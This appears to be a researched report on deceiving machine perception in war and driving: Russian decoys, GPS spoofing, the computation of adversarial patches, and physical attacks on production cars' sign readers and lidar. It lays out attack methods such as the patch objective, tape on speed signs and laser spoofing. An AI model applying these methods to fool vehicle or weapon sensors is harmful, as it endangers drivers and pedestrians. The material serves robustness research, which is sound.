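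In another case, the deception was clearly aimed at people. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (December 2026) describes a dummy of the Kozerog, a mobile launcher, that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found. The brigade's spokesperson, Oleksii Falin, explained that when Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone crews search for the weapon responsible. If they first find an exposed dummy, they may stop looking before they find the real weapon, which is nearby and much better hidden. Russian troops had also made a damaged tank look like the one that had been firing, while the working tank sat in a separate shelter.

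Cases like this give a skewed picture of how well decoys work. The 42nd Brigade could publish its footage because it had recognised the dummy, but an army that never discovers its mistake cannot report it. Sometimes the attacker's own video reveals the mistake, as in Russian footage of a drone striking an imitation M777 howitzer, described by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence think tank. The institute says better decoys have forced operators to compare data from several sensors and watch how a suspected target behaves. AI recognition models help, but the institute thinks fully automatic recognition of decoys is still out of reach.

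David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, was less optimistic about simple decoys. He said in August 2024 that an adversary with advanced algorithms would immediately discount an inflatable F-35 unless the decoy also reproduced the aircraft's signature and the normal activity around it. His view and the institute's are both opinions, and both could be right about different decoys and software.

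Russia also launches small decoy drones, the Gerbera and Parodiya, alongside its Shahed attack drones to give Ukraine's air defences more targets to deal with. www1.ru's *Geran decoys with Luneburg lens are being massively used against air defense* (2026) describes decoys with plywood and foam bodies and model-aircraft engines. (Geran is Russia's name for the Shaheds it builds.) These decoys would normally look much smaller than a Shahed on radar, so they carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar reflection to match.

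The lens is a ball whose refractive index falls from the centre to the surface. It focuses an incoming radar beam onto a point on the far side, where a metal layer reflects the beam back the way it came. An ideal lens of radius *a* has a radar cross-section, or apparent size on radar, of 4π³*a*⁴/*λ*², where *λ* is the radar's wavelength. A ball 20 centimetres across would have a cross-section of about 1.2 square metres at a wavelength of 10 centimetres. Doubling the ball's width would make the cross-section 16 times as large.

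Estimates of how many of the drones are decoys are fairly consistent:

- In December 2025, Russia launched 5,131 drones, of which 3,065 were strike drones, according to Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. That leaves 40% as decoys.
- In April 2026, decoys made up 35% of 6,583 drones, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation.
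- A Ukrainian Air Force spokesman put the share at about 40% in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.
- Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, cites media reports of 50%.

Reported costs vary more. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* gives $2,000 to $3,000 for a Gerbera and $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed-136, while Maurin puts the decoys at under $10,000. A Western surface-to-air missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars, far more than a Gerbera it might be fired at. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, about the same as the decoy by Frontliner's figures.

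The Gerbera is mainly a decoy, but it can carry a warhead of up to 2.5 kilograms (LB.ua, 2026), so "unarmed" is only roughly accurate. Ukrainian military intelligence has described a new version, the Gerbera-2, with a 25-kilogram warhead and a range of 1,200 kilometres (Rushton, 2026, *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*). A crew that treats an armed Gerbera as a threat is right to do so, even if it mistakes the drone for a Shahed.

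All these shares describe what Russia launched. Measuring the effect of the deception would require knowing how many interceptors Ukraine fired at decoys and how many Shaheds got through as a result. The decoys are also meant mainly to fool radar, which receives an echo rather than a picture, so their success or failure is weak evidence of whether a camera and a trained detector would confuse a Gerbera with a Shahed.

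### Corrupting a signal

A weapon can also go wrong because it doesn't know where it is. Many drones and missiles navigate with satellite receivers, which measure how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. Multiplying each delay by the speed of light gives a distance. The receiver's clock is slightly off, however, so each measured distance *dᵢ* contains the same error:

*dᵢ* = |**x** − **s***ᵢ*| + *cb*

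Here **x** is the receiver's position, **s***ᵢ* the known position of satellite *i*, *c* the speed of light and *b* the clock error. The three coordinates of **x** and the clock error make four unknowns, and signals from four satellites are enough to solve for them.

A spoofer transmits imitations of the satellite signals, with delays that fit a false position. Real signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. The signals travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a tiny change in timing can move the computed position a long way. If the spoofer changes the timing gradually and keeps the signals consistent with one another, the receiver can still compute a position that fits them all and may not detect the deception. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate.

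Suppose a drone is flying to a fuel depot when a spoofer shifts its computed position two kilometres to the east. The autopilot steers west to correct, and the drone dives into a field two kilometres from the depot. This is a navigation failure. An onboard camera could have produced clear images throughout, and a detector could have correctly classified the field as empty.

The distinction is less obvious when a drone reports targets to other weapons. Its perception system may correctly find a truck 300 metres ahead. To place the truck on a map, the software adds that distance to the drone's position, so a spoofed receiver will give the truck the wrong coordinates. A missile sent there will miss, although the detector neither overlooked a target nor reported a false one. Counting the miss as a perception failure would make the detector look worse than it is, and engineers might waste time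 retraining it.

Navigation failures can still lead to perception failures. If a drone has drifted over a town, its camera will record civilian trucks where its developers expected military ones, and its detector may misclassify one as a target.

Public evidence about spoofing in Ukraine is hard to separate from evidence about jamming. Ukrinform reports that air defences "shot down or jammed" 349 of 433 missiles and drones, but gives no figure for spoofing. StrategyPage's *The Russian October Air Campaign In Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine can jam a Geran's satellite navigation near the target. The drone can then use an inertial backup, which estimates its position from its own measured movements. The backup is less accurate than satellite navigation, but radio signals can't disrupt it.

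Interference with radio and satellite signals also gives armies a reason to adopt machine vision. Newdick notes that AI makes cheap drones more resistant to electronic warfare, partly because they depend less on a radio link to an operator. A drone that can recognise a truck by itself may still reach it when the link fails, so the defender has more reason to paint the truck in a way that deceives the drone's vision.

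### Fooling operators and fooling models

In January 2025, at a command post in Pokrovsk, Édouard Maurin made a fake radio call, pretending to be in a trench that the Russians might have captured. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to check, which revealed who held the trench. Maurin later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys that imitate the signals of military units, so he has a commercial interest in battlefield deception.

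In his article, Maurin argues that armies should now aim their deception at the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as at the enemy commander. But the reaction he saw in Pokrovsk was human, and he writes that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting chain is automated. These caveats are more credible because he sells decoys and would benefit from claiming more.

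How well a deception works on people is a poor guide to how well it works on machine-vision models. In early 2026, Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Russia had begun fitting Shahed drones with mock R-60 air-to-air missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses*.

He said the aim was to intimidate Ukrainian aircrews and draw the attention of interceptor units. A pilot who sees a missile may keep a distance, but the missile would not deter a detector trained only to find Shaheds. The dummy Kozerog likewise depends on a crew reasoning about where the shells came from, which a detector that only labels objects does not do. Striped trucks can deceive a detector, but a person can spot them easily.

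Whether a deception must fool the software, the operator or both also depends on how they divide the work. Where software flags targets and an operator approves them, a decoy has to fool both. If it fools the software eight times in ten and the operator five times in ten, and their errors are independent, it will draw fire four times in ten. If the drone attacks without approval, the decoy will draw fire eight times in ten. A hidden truck may only have to get past the software, because the operator never sees what the software fails to flag. Researchers have tested computed patterns for vehicles directly on detectors, and these patterns are meant to fool only the software.

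Maurin also hypothesizes that a convincing imitation may work the first time a classifier processes it, but that a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label the same signature as fake. He further hypothesizes that even a rejected decoy may use up some of the system's processing capacity or an analyst's attention.

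## Do unusual inputs and deceptive inputs exploit the same weakness?

The white trailer that Joshua Brown's Tesla hit in Florida in 2016 was a benign unusual input, because nobody put it there to fool the car. A printed pattern that hides a person from a detector is a deceptive input. If both kinds of input cause errors for the same reason, a car's record with benign unusual inputs would also indicate how well a weapon's detector could handle enemy deception. If the reasons differ, a detector could handle every unusual road scene and still be easy to deceive.

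If unusual and deceptive inputs exploit the same weakness, models that cope better with unusual scenes should be harder to deceive, and training that reduces one kind of error should also reduce the other. Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in computer tests on still images.

### How an attacker computes a pattern

To fool a detector, an attacker adjusts the picture rather than the filters that developers adjust during training. In a white-box attack, the attacker can calculate how changing each pixel of a patch would affect the detector's score, and then alters every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the score. Repeating this step many times produces an adversarial patch. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and may have to design the patch on a different one, hoping it will also work on the target.

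A patch computed for a single photograph tends to stop working when the camera moves. The attacker therefore looks for a patch that works on average over many photographs and viewing conditions, and that a printer can reproduce. In simplified form, the task is to find the patch *p* that minimises

E[*S*(*x*, *t*, *p*)] + *αN*(*p*) + *βV*(*p*)

Here *x* is a photograph of the object to be hidden, and *t* is a set of viewing conditions such as angle, distance and lighting. The software pastes the patch into the photograph under those conditions, and *S* is the highest score the detector gives the object. E is the expected value, or average, over many random choices of *x* and *t*, which researchers call "expectation over transformation".

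Averaging over camera directions can change which patch the optimisation selects. Suppose one patch lowers the detection score from 0.9 to 0.1 when the camera is in front but leaves it at 0.9 from the side, for an average of 0.5. Another patch lowers the score to 0.3 from both directions, so the optimisation selects it for its lower average. With a detection threshold of 0.5, this second patch hides the object from both directions, while the first hides it only from the front.

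The other two terms are penalties, weighted by *α* and *β*. *N* measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce. *V* adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages fine detail that a distant camera would blur away. If the weights are too high, the patch will print well but fail to deceive, and if they are too low, it may work only on a screen.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the averaging step in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. They attacked a classifier, a model that gives a whole image a single label. They 3D-printed a turtle with computed surface colours and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in 2. It had labelled an ordinary printed turtle correctly every time.

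Unlike the turtle, which still had to look like a turtle, the sticker in *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) could be conspicuous. The researchers computed it to work in any scene by averaging over backgrounds and positions as well. When they put it on a table beside a banana, the classifier's answer changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. A picture of a real toaster, which is in effect a small decoy, worked far less well because it contained less of whatever the model associates with toasters.

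In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked road-sign classifiers with stickers that resembled graffiti, so that passers-by would ignore them. They doubted that simulated viewing conditions would capture every physical effect, so they added photographs of real signs taken at various distances and angles. They also used a penalty for unprintable colours from earlier work on spectacle frames that fooled face recognition.

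A detector is harder to deceive than a classifier. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) explains that patches made for classifiers usually fail against detectors, because a detector proposes many boxes and the attacker has to deal with all of them. It also describes an early detector patch that worked in software but had pixel values outside the range possible in a real image.

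Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, combined the three terms to hide people from a detector. People are a harder subject than stop signs because their clothing, size and posture vary, while stop signs all look much the same. The best patch, which lowered the detector's score for the presence of any object, cut the share of people detected from 100% to 26%. The starting figure is 100% because the detector's own output served as the answer key. Lowering only the score for "person" was much less effective, leaving 78% of people detected, and tended to make the detector report something else. One patch came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one.

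The researchers measured these percentages with patches pasted into photographs. They also filmed people holding a printed patch and reported that it worked quite well, but gave no percentage.

Some of the effect did not depend on how the patch was computed. A patch of random noise lowered the share of people detected to 87%, presumably because it covered part of the body, so covering accounts for about 13 of the 74 percentage points lost. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) recently found that, in overhead images, most of the raw success against detectors came simply from the presence of an applied object. A branch across a road sign causes the same kind of error, so an attack success rate measured without a control such as a random-noise patch mixes ordinary failures with those caused by the computed pattern.

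### Evidence for a shared weakness

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples are unsurprising, even in an otherwise accurate model, because they follow from the ordinary mistakes that models make on noisy images.

The argument treats each possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for every pixel value. The images that a model gets wrong fill part of this space. Random noise moves a clean image in a random direction, while an attacker moves it straight towards the nearest error. In the simplest case, a flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers, and the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

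*d* = −*σ*Φ⁻¹(*μ*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, *μ* (below one half) is the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part has a standard deviation of *σ* however many pixels there are.

Suppose that adding noise with *σ* = 0.1 to a small colour image with 3,072 pixel values causes an error 1% of the time. The nearest error is then 0.23 from the original image, while a typical noisy copy is *σ*√3072, or about 5.5, away. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change about 24 times smaller than the typical random one. Ford and colleagues tested several neural networks and found errors at roughly the distances that the formula gives, even though the networks' boundaries aren't flat.

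The formula covers small changes spread across the whole image. A patch changes some pixels drastically and leaves the rest unchanged, so the formula can't predict how often a patch will succeed. But it explains how a model can classify 99% of randomly disturbed images correctly and still misclassify a slightly different image that an attacker could find.

An attacker may not have to alter an image. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected unmodified photographs that fool classifiers. A standard classifier failed to recognise 8,925 (11%) of 81,413 dragonfly pictures from a nature website. Further filtering reduced these to 1,452, from which they chose 80 clear pictures by hand. They did the same for 200 kinds of object and ended up with 7,500 photographs.

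A classifier that had played no part in selecting these photographs recognised only about 2% of them. Ordinary classifiers usually recognise at least 90% of normal pictures of the same objects, and the researchers estimated that people would recognise about 90% of the difficult ones. The errors often came from misleading cues. For example, classifiers labelled pictures of hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and associated snow with shovels.

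Each of these photographs is a benign unusual input, since the photographer wasn't trying to fool anyone, but the collection is adversarial because people chose them to make models fail. Selection alone raised the error rate from roughly 10% to nearly 100%, and much of the effect transferred to models that the researchers hadn't used to select the photographs.

The odd poses that Cummings reproduced in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) are another borderline case. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire engine, at random angles and distances. For the median object, a leading classifier gave the right label in only 3% of poses. Tilting an object about eight degrees from a pose the classifier had recognised could be enough to cause an error. The researchers cite the 2016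 Tesla crash as a possible real-world example of the same problem.

The random poses included upside-down buses, which are rare in traffic, and distant objects that took up little of the picture, which the classifier handled worse than close ones. The 3% therefore doesn't estimate how often it would fail in traffic. Of the poses that the first classifier got wrong with high confidence, 99.9% also fooled an older classifier, AlexNet. But AlexNet got 99.7% of random poses wrong, so this is hardly evidence that the two models share particular weaknesses. The 75.5% that fooled a detector trained on a different set of photographs may be more informative. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the training photographs are partly to blame, since people tend to photograph objects from a few familiar angles.

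*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested a wider range of detectors and found that, for most methods, those with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher accuracy under a simple computed attack. A shared weakness would produce this pattern, but accuracy under attack also depends partly on ordinary accuracy, since a detector that starts at 30% has less to lose than one that starts at 60%.

### Evidence for separate weaknesses

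Adversarial training is a well-known defence against computed attacks. Developers attack the model during training and teach it the right answer each time. If unusual scenes caused errors through the same weakness, adversarial training should help with them too.

Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained model did better than an ordinary one on noisy or blurred images, but worse on images with fog or severely reduced contrast. With severely reduced contrast, its accuracy was 55%, compared with 86% for the ordinary model. Hendrycks and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model on their difficult photographs, and its accuracy was 1.7%, compared with 2.2% for an ordinary model. Both figures are so close to zero that we can conclude only that the training didn't help.

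*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many models and found that resistance to computed attacks or artificial noise was at most weakly correlated with performance under natural distribution shifts. Most existing remedies gave little or no benefit under these shifts, but training on more data helped.

The same pattern appears in newer models. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Some were versions of CLIP that developers had hardened against computed attacks. These did worse than ordinary CLIP on both Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs (34% right) and photographs of objects with misleading paper labels attached (32% right). SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did better in nearly all the tests, and Jia and colleagues suggest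 that more varied training data may be the reason.

Hardening a model against deceptive inputs might make it worse at handling unusual ones, because it changes which cues the model uses. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) links adversarial training to reliance on spurious features, which are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but don't cause it, such as snow around a shovel. Such a cue can be hard for an attacker to disturb with small pixel changes, but it fails when the shovel is in a garage.

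These studies mostly concern defences against small changes to the whole image. Brown and colleagues had already warned that such defences might not stop a large, visible patch. Resistance to one computed attack doesn't guarantee resistance to another, so there is little reason to expect it to carry over to fog.

The other test of a shared weakness is whether models that handle unusual scenes well are harder to deceive. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, provide the most useful figures, because some of their test pictures came from Waymo's cars. They computed a separate patch for each of eleven current models, using everyday photographs and full knowledge of the model, then pasted the patches digitally onto people in 999 street pictures. Even without a patch, every model found fewer people in the street pictures than in the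 everyday photographs. To rule out the effect of covering the body, the researchers counted only pictures in which the model could still find the person behind a plain grey square.

| Model | People found in everyday photographs, no patch | People found in street pictures, no patch | Attack success rate in street pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 96% | 75% | 86% |
| YOLO26s | 96% | 76% | 39% |
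| GDINO-Tiny | 97% | 90% | 62% |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 96% | 88% | 6% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 95% | 51% | 10% |

The everyday photographs in the table are from COCO, a standard collection. The first two models are detectors of similar size from the same family and are almost equally good at finding people in the street, but the patch worked more than twice as often on YOLO11s. MiniCPM-V, a vision-language model, missed about half the people without any patch, yet its patch rarely made it miss people it could otherwise find. Across all eleven models, the correlation between the share of people found in the street pictures and the attack success rate on those pictures is about 0.03, or practically zero.

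Eleven models are a small sample, and a low success rate may mean only that the attack was weak. Attacks on vision-language models had to suppress the text that introduces a box, which may be less effective than lowering a detector's score directly. The weakest models were also tested on fewer and probably easier pictures, because the test counted only people they could already find. Even so, someone choosing among these models by their performance on ordinary street pictures would have learned almost nothing about how easily a patch could deceive each model.

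Ordinary image damage seems to affect detectors more evenly. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four recent detectors, including close relatives of two in Liang and colleagues' study, on images with increasing artificial damage, and all four lost accuracy in a similar way. Such damage can still be the greater danger for some systems. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that vision-language models are very sensitive to changes in an image's geometry and resolution, and argues that disturbances like these can account for most of the risk of rare, severe failures even without an attacker.

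Unusual scenes can also change the kind of failure that patches cause. With patches on the familiar kinds of photograph, the vision-language model InternVL3-2B returned no box in 57% of the pictures that counted and a misplaced box in only 1%. On the street pictures, missing boxes fell to 5% and misplaced boxes rose to 30%. Liang and colleagues consider a misplaced box potentially more dangerous, because later software can detect a missing box but may accept a misplaced one as normal.

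### Old tricks and newer models

Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs no longer fool classifiers as reliably as they once did. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) compared 962 classifiers on them. Many of those with less than 80% accuracy on ordinary pictures got almost none of the difficult photographs right, but above that level accuracy on them rose quickly. This doesn't necessarily mean that general progress is eliminating natural errors while computed attacks still work.

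That comparison is unfair because the photographs were chosen to defeat classifiers from before 2020, whereas Liang and colleagues computed a new patch for each current model. Old computed patterns also work less well on newer models. When Liang and colleagues tested pictures of people wearing shirts with patterns that earlier researchers had computed against older detectors, all eleven models still found at least 95% of the wearers. For a fair comparison of natural and computed errors, researchers would have to search for new difficult photographs for each new model, just as attackers compute new patches.

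Unusual and deceptive inputs probably share a cause but need separate remedies. Models learn cues that work for their training images, and those cues can mislead them in scenes that arise by chance or that an enemy creates. But adversarial training may not help with natural scenes, and a model that performs well in natural scenes may still be vulnerable to a patch designed to deceive it. Driving data can therefore reveal errors that a similar detector in a weapon might also make, but not how easily someone could compute a pattern to deceive that detector.

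### What an enemy can learn from accidents

An enemy can copy an error that an accident has already revealed, without having to compute a pattern. Shortly after Tesla disclosed the Florida crash in 2016, *Robot War and the Future of Perceptual Deception*, an essay on the architecture site BLDGBLOG, observed that engineers would study the crash to prevent another, but that people who wanted to confuse military robots could study it to learn how to cause similar errors. If a white trailer could blend into a bright sky by chance, someone could make an object blend in deliberately.

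The BLDGBLOG essay also cites an interview with John Rogers, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech. Rubber sheeting that protected his laboratory's corridor walls from robots absorbed the laser light the robots used to navigate. Mirrors made them act as if there were more rooms beyond the glass. These errors were harmless in the laboratory, but the essay describes an imagined besieged city that installs such materials on purpose. The robots' errors were real, but this use of them is speculation, and the essay reports no test of it.

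Deliberately recreating the conditions that led to an accident can make a rare error more frequent. A white trailer seldom crosses the road against a bright sky, so failing to detect one in those conditions adds little to a car's crash rate. An army that knew of the error could try to recreate those conditions wherever it had something to hide. It would still need to find out whether the enemy's detector made the same mistake, since a weapon may use different sensors and training data from a car.

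The examples can be sorted by whether someone meant to cause an error and whether they tried the input on a model first.

| Input | Arranged to cause an error? | Tried on a model first? |
|---|---|---|
| White trailer against a bright sky | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs | No, but people selected them for it | Yes |
| Russia's striped trucks | Apparently | Not known |
| Adversarial patch | Yes | Yes, throughout the computation |

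Russian crews evidently painted the stripes on purpose, but there is no public evidence that anyone computed the design against a particular model, as with an adversarial patch. If the stripes work because they look unlike the training images, as experts expected, they cause errors in the same way as benign unusual inputs. In that case, research on natural distribution shift is probably a better guide to their effect than the success rates of computed patches.

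The odd-pose experiments suggest that retraining might help mainly with the objects used in it. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on pictures of their 30 objects in random poses, and its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On other objects of the same kinds that were not in the training set, the error rate was still 89%. Retraining a model on zebra-striped trucks might likewise do little to help it recognize trucks painted with swirls.

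Russia could also make the paint more effective without computing a pattern. In the odd-pose experiment, the simplest search that Alcorn and colleagues tried needed only the model's labels and scores, although the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the experiment as a white-box attack. The textbook places it on the boundary between computed attacks and natural distribution shift. The researchers picked wrong labels that had already come up often for each object, then searched for poses that would produce them. Trying poses more or less at random succeeded in 78% of attempts for the median case, compared with 92% for a method that improved the pose step by step. An army could therefore test paint schemes on a captured drone without knowing how its detector works internally.

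## Do physical attacks fool production cars?

Researchers have tested altered signs and road markings on production cars, and some of these attacks worked every time. But the attacks that worked on one car did not carry over well to others, and in the largest set of tests nearly all the attacks failed. Cars are easier to test than military drones because anyone can buy or rent one, while an army would have to capture a drone before it could test paint schemes on it.

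The tested cars were mostly ordinary models with driver assistance, while most of the crash data come from robotaxis. Tesla's Autopilot appears in both the tests and the crash data, but an analyst usually has to compare crashes involving one product with attacks on another that uses similar technology.

### Early demonstrations

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried to make speed-limit signs that a commercial sign reader would misread. The attack was black-box, so they designed the signs to fool their own classifier and relied on the same signs also fooling the commercial reader. They altered the signs only in shades of grey, which a driver might take for wear or sun damage. To save on printing, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles and ran the photographs through a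 second classifier. About 100 signs fooled it from more than 90% of the usable viewpoints, and the researchers picked some of these by hand to print at full size.

They then drove a car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car's sign reader, either by making it report the wrong speed limit or by freezing it for about a minute. The printed signs had already passed two rounds of selection, so computed signs in general would have fooled it less often. On the other hand, the researchers counted an attack as failed if the reader ignored the sign, although a driver relying on the reader would have missed the speed limit.

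An attacker might care more about how consistent the successful signs were than about the 40%. Those signs fooled the sign reader on almost every lap, so an attacker could usually find out whether a sign worked with a single rehearsal.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes two attacks on a Tesla's cameras. In one, a computed image on a display in front of the car switched on the wipers in dry weather. Tesla replied that drivers would not encounter a television directly in front of their windscreen.

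The lab's other attack targeted lane markings. The lab could hide a lane line from the car, but only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. It then placed a few small stickers on the road at a junction, which made the car detect a lane that did not exist. With automatic steering on, the car followed the stickers into the oncoming lane. Tesla said this was not a real-world concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so.

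Tencent Keen Security Lab suspected that lane lines were hard to hide from Tesla's model because Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered ones. If so, the training prepared the model for worn paint, an unusual but benign input, and may also have made it more likely to mistake a few stickers for a lane line. A good record on badly marked roads would not have revealed this weakness.

In 2020 the computer security company McAfee reported a simpler trick. Its researchers had used stickers to make the cameras in two 2016 Teslas read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They tried fewer stickers until a two-inch strip of black tape across the middle of the 3 had the same effect. When the driver turned on cruise control by double-tapping the lever, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked.

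The camera in the car was easier to fool than the classifier in McAfee's laboratory, which still read signs correctly when the researchers covered part of them or put stickers in random places. The researchers also did not have to compute the shape of the tape. Dirt or damage in the same place might have caused the same error, so this attack is close to the boundary between deceptive inputs and unusual but benign ones.

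The tape did not fool a newer version of the camera in a 2020 car, although McAfee tested it very little. Tesla had stopped using that supplier's cameras in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. Claims Journal (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the problem a serious risk to motorists.

### Thirty combinations on four cars

Each of these demonstrations involved one sign reader or one make of car. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent cars from popular brands to test how widely such attacks work. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, without revealing which four they tested or which car produced which results.

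Wang and colleagues chose three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign. All three had already transferred between research models in physical tests, and one came from the same group as Eykholt and colleagues' graffiti-like stickers. Wang and colleagues recomputed each attack on two publicly available detectors, which gave them six stickers for each type of sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, so there were five functions to attack and 30 combinations of sticker and function.

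The researchers tested the cars on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons and at 5 mph. They ran each combination three times and counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it. Without stickers, the cars displayed the right sign every time.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded in all three runs, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. The published rates were also a poor guide to which attack would work. The attack with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, fooled none of the cars, while one of the two successful stickers came from an attack with a published rate of 18.9%.

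With only three runs per combination, a sticker that worked half the time would succeed in all three in one case out of eight. But none of the 30 combinations gave mixed results, which suggests that a given sticker usually either works on a given car or doesn't. The 6.7% success rate therefore applies to an attacker who picks a sticker and a car without testing them. Someone with access to the vulnerable car model could try all six stop-sign stickers and keep the two that worked.

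### How a car's memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that memory explained part of the gap between research models and production cars. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software typically discards an object within three seconds, but these cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorisation.

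A car with such a memory needs to detect a real sign only once as it approaches, so an attacker trying to hide the sign must keep the car from detecting it for the whole approach. Getting the car to accept a fake sign requires fooling it only once.

To estimate the effect, Wang and colleagues divide the approach into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. If the detector can read the sign from a distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v* and storing the sign takes a time *t*, then *m* = *d*/(*vt*). With *fⱼ* as the attack success rate in segment *j*, the chance of fooling the car over the whole approach is

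hiding a sign: *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *fₘ*

faking a sign: 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *fₘ*)

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second, can read a sign from 25 metres away and needs half a second to store it. The approach then divides into five segments of 5 metres each. If an attack succeeds half the time in each segment, it has a 3.1% chance (0.5⁵) of hiding a real sign and a 96.9% chance of making the car accept a fake one. To hide the sign on half of all approaches, the attack would have to succeed about 87% of the time in each segment.

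The effect is large for real attacks too. When Wang and colleagues repeated one of the sticker attacks with full knowledge of the detector, it hid a stop sign in 57% of images on average, but in only 10% of those taken from 5 to 10 metres away. Their formula gives it a 6.6% success rate over a whole approach to the sign. For another attack, the formula gives 45% for hiding a sign and 88% for faking one, although faking worked in only about a third as many individual images as hiding.

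Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one segment doesn't affect the chance of success in the next. A sticker that works from 20 metres may well work from 15 for the same reason. If the attack in the example always either succeeded in every segment or failed in every segment, the chance of hiding the sign would be 50% rather than 3.1%. The all-or-nothing results on the four cars suggest that the formula may underestimate how often hiding attacks succeed.

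Memory also can't explain all of the failures:

| Car and sign | Remembered the sign after a minute? | Stickers that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| First car, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| Second car, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Second car, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Third car, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Fourth car, 25 mph sign | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The first car resisted every sticker even though it had no lasting memory, and the only car the stickers fooled had one. The cars' detectors must also differ in ways that matter, but outsiders can't inspect them.

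The low speed may have helped the cars detect the sign. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so the cars had many more chances to detect it than they would have had in traffic. Hiding attacks could therefore succeed more often at normal speeds than they did in the car park.

Similarly, a weapon that stored every target it detected would probably be harder to fool with camouflage and easier to fool with decoys.

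### Attacks on laser scanners

Robotaxis usually carry lidar as well as cameras. Lidar times laser reflections, so printed colours have little effect on it. An attacker can instead aim a laser at the sensor. Timed pulses create points where there is no object, while a rapid stream of pulses can make the points from a real object disappear. Researchers call both methods spoofing, although the second is closer to jamming.

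In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested lidar spoofing on a private road. Their device could track an approaching car from 110 metres away and keep a laser on its roof-mounted lidar. With the car travelling at 60 km/h, the laser hid a pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly its braking distance at that speed, excluding reaction time. No driving software was in control, so the test did not show how a self-driving car would have responded.

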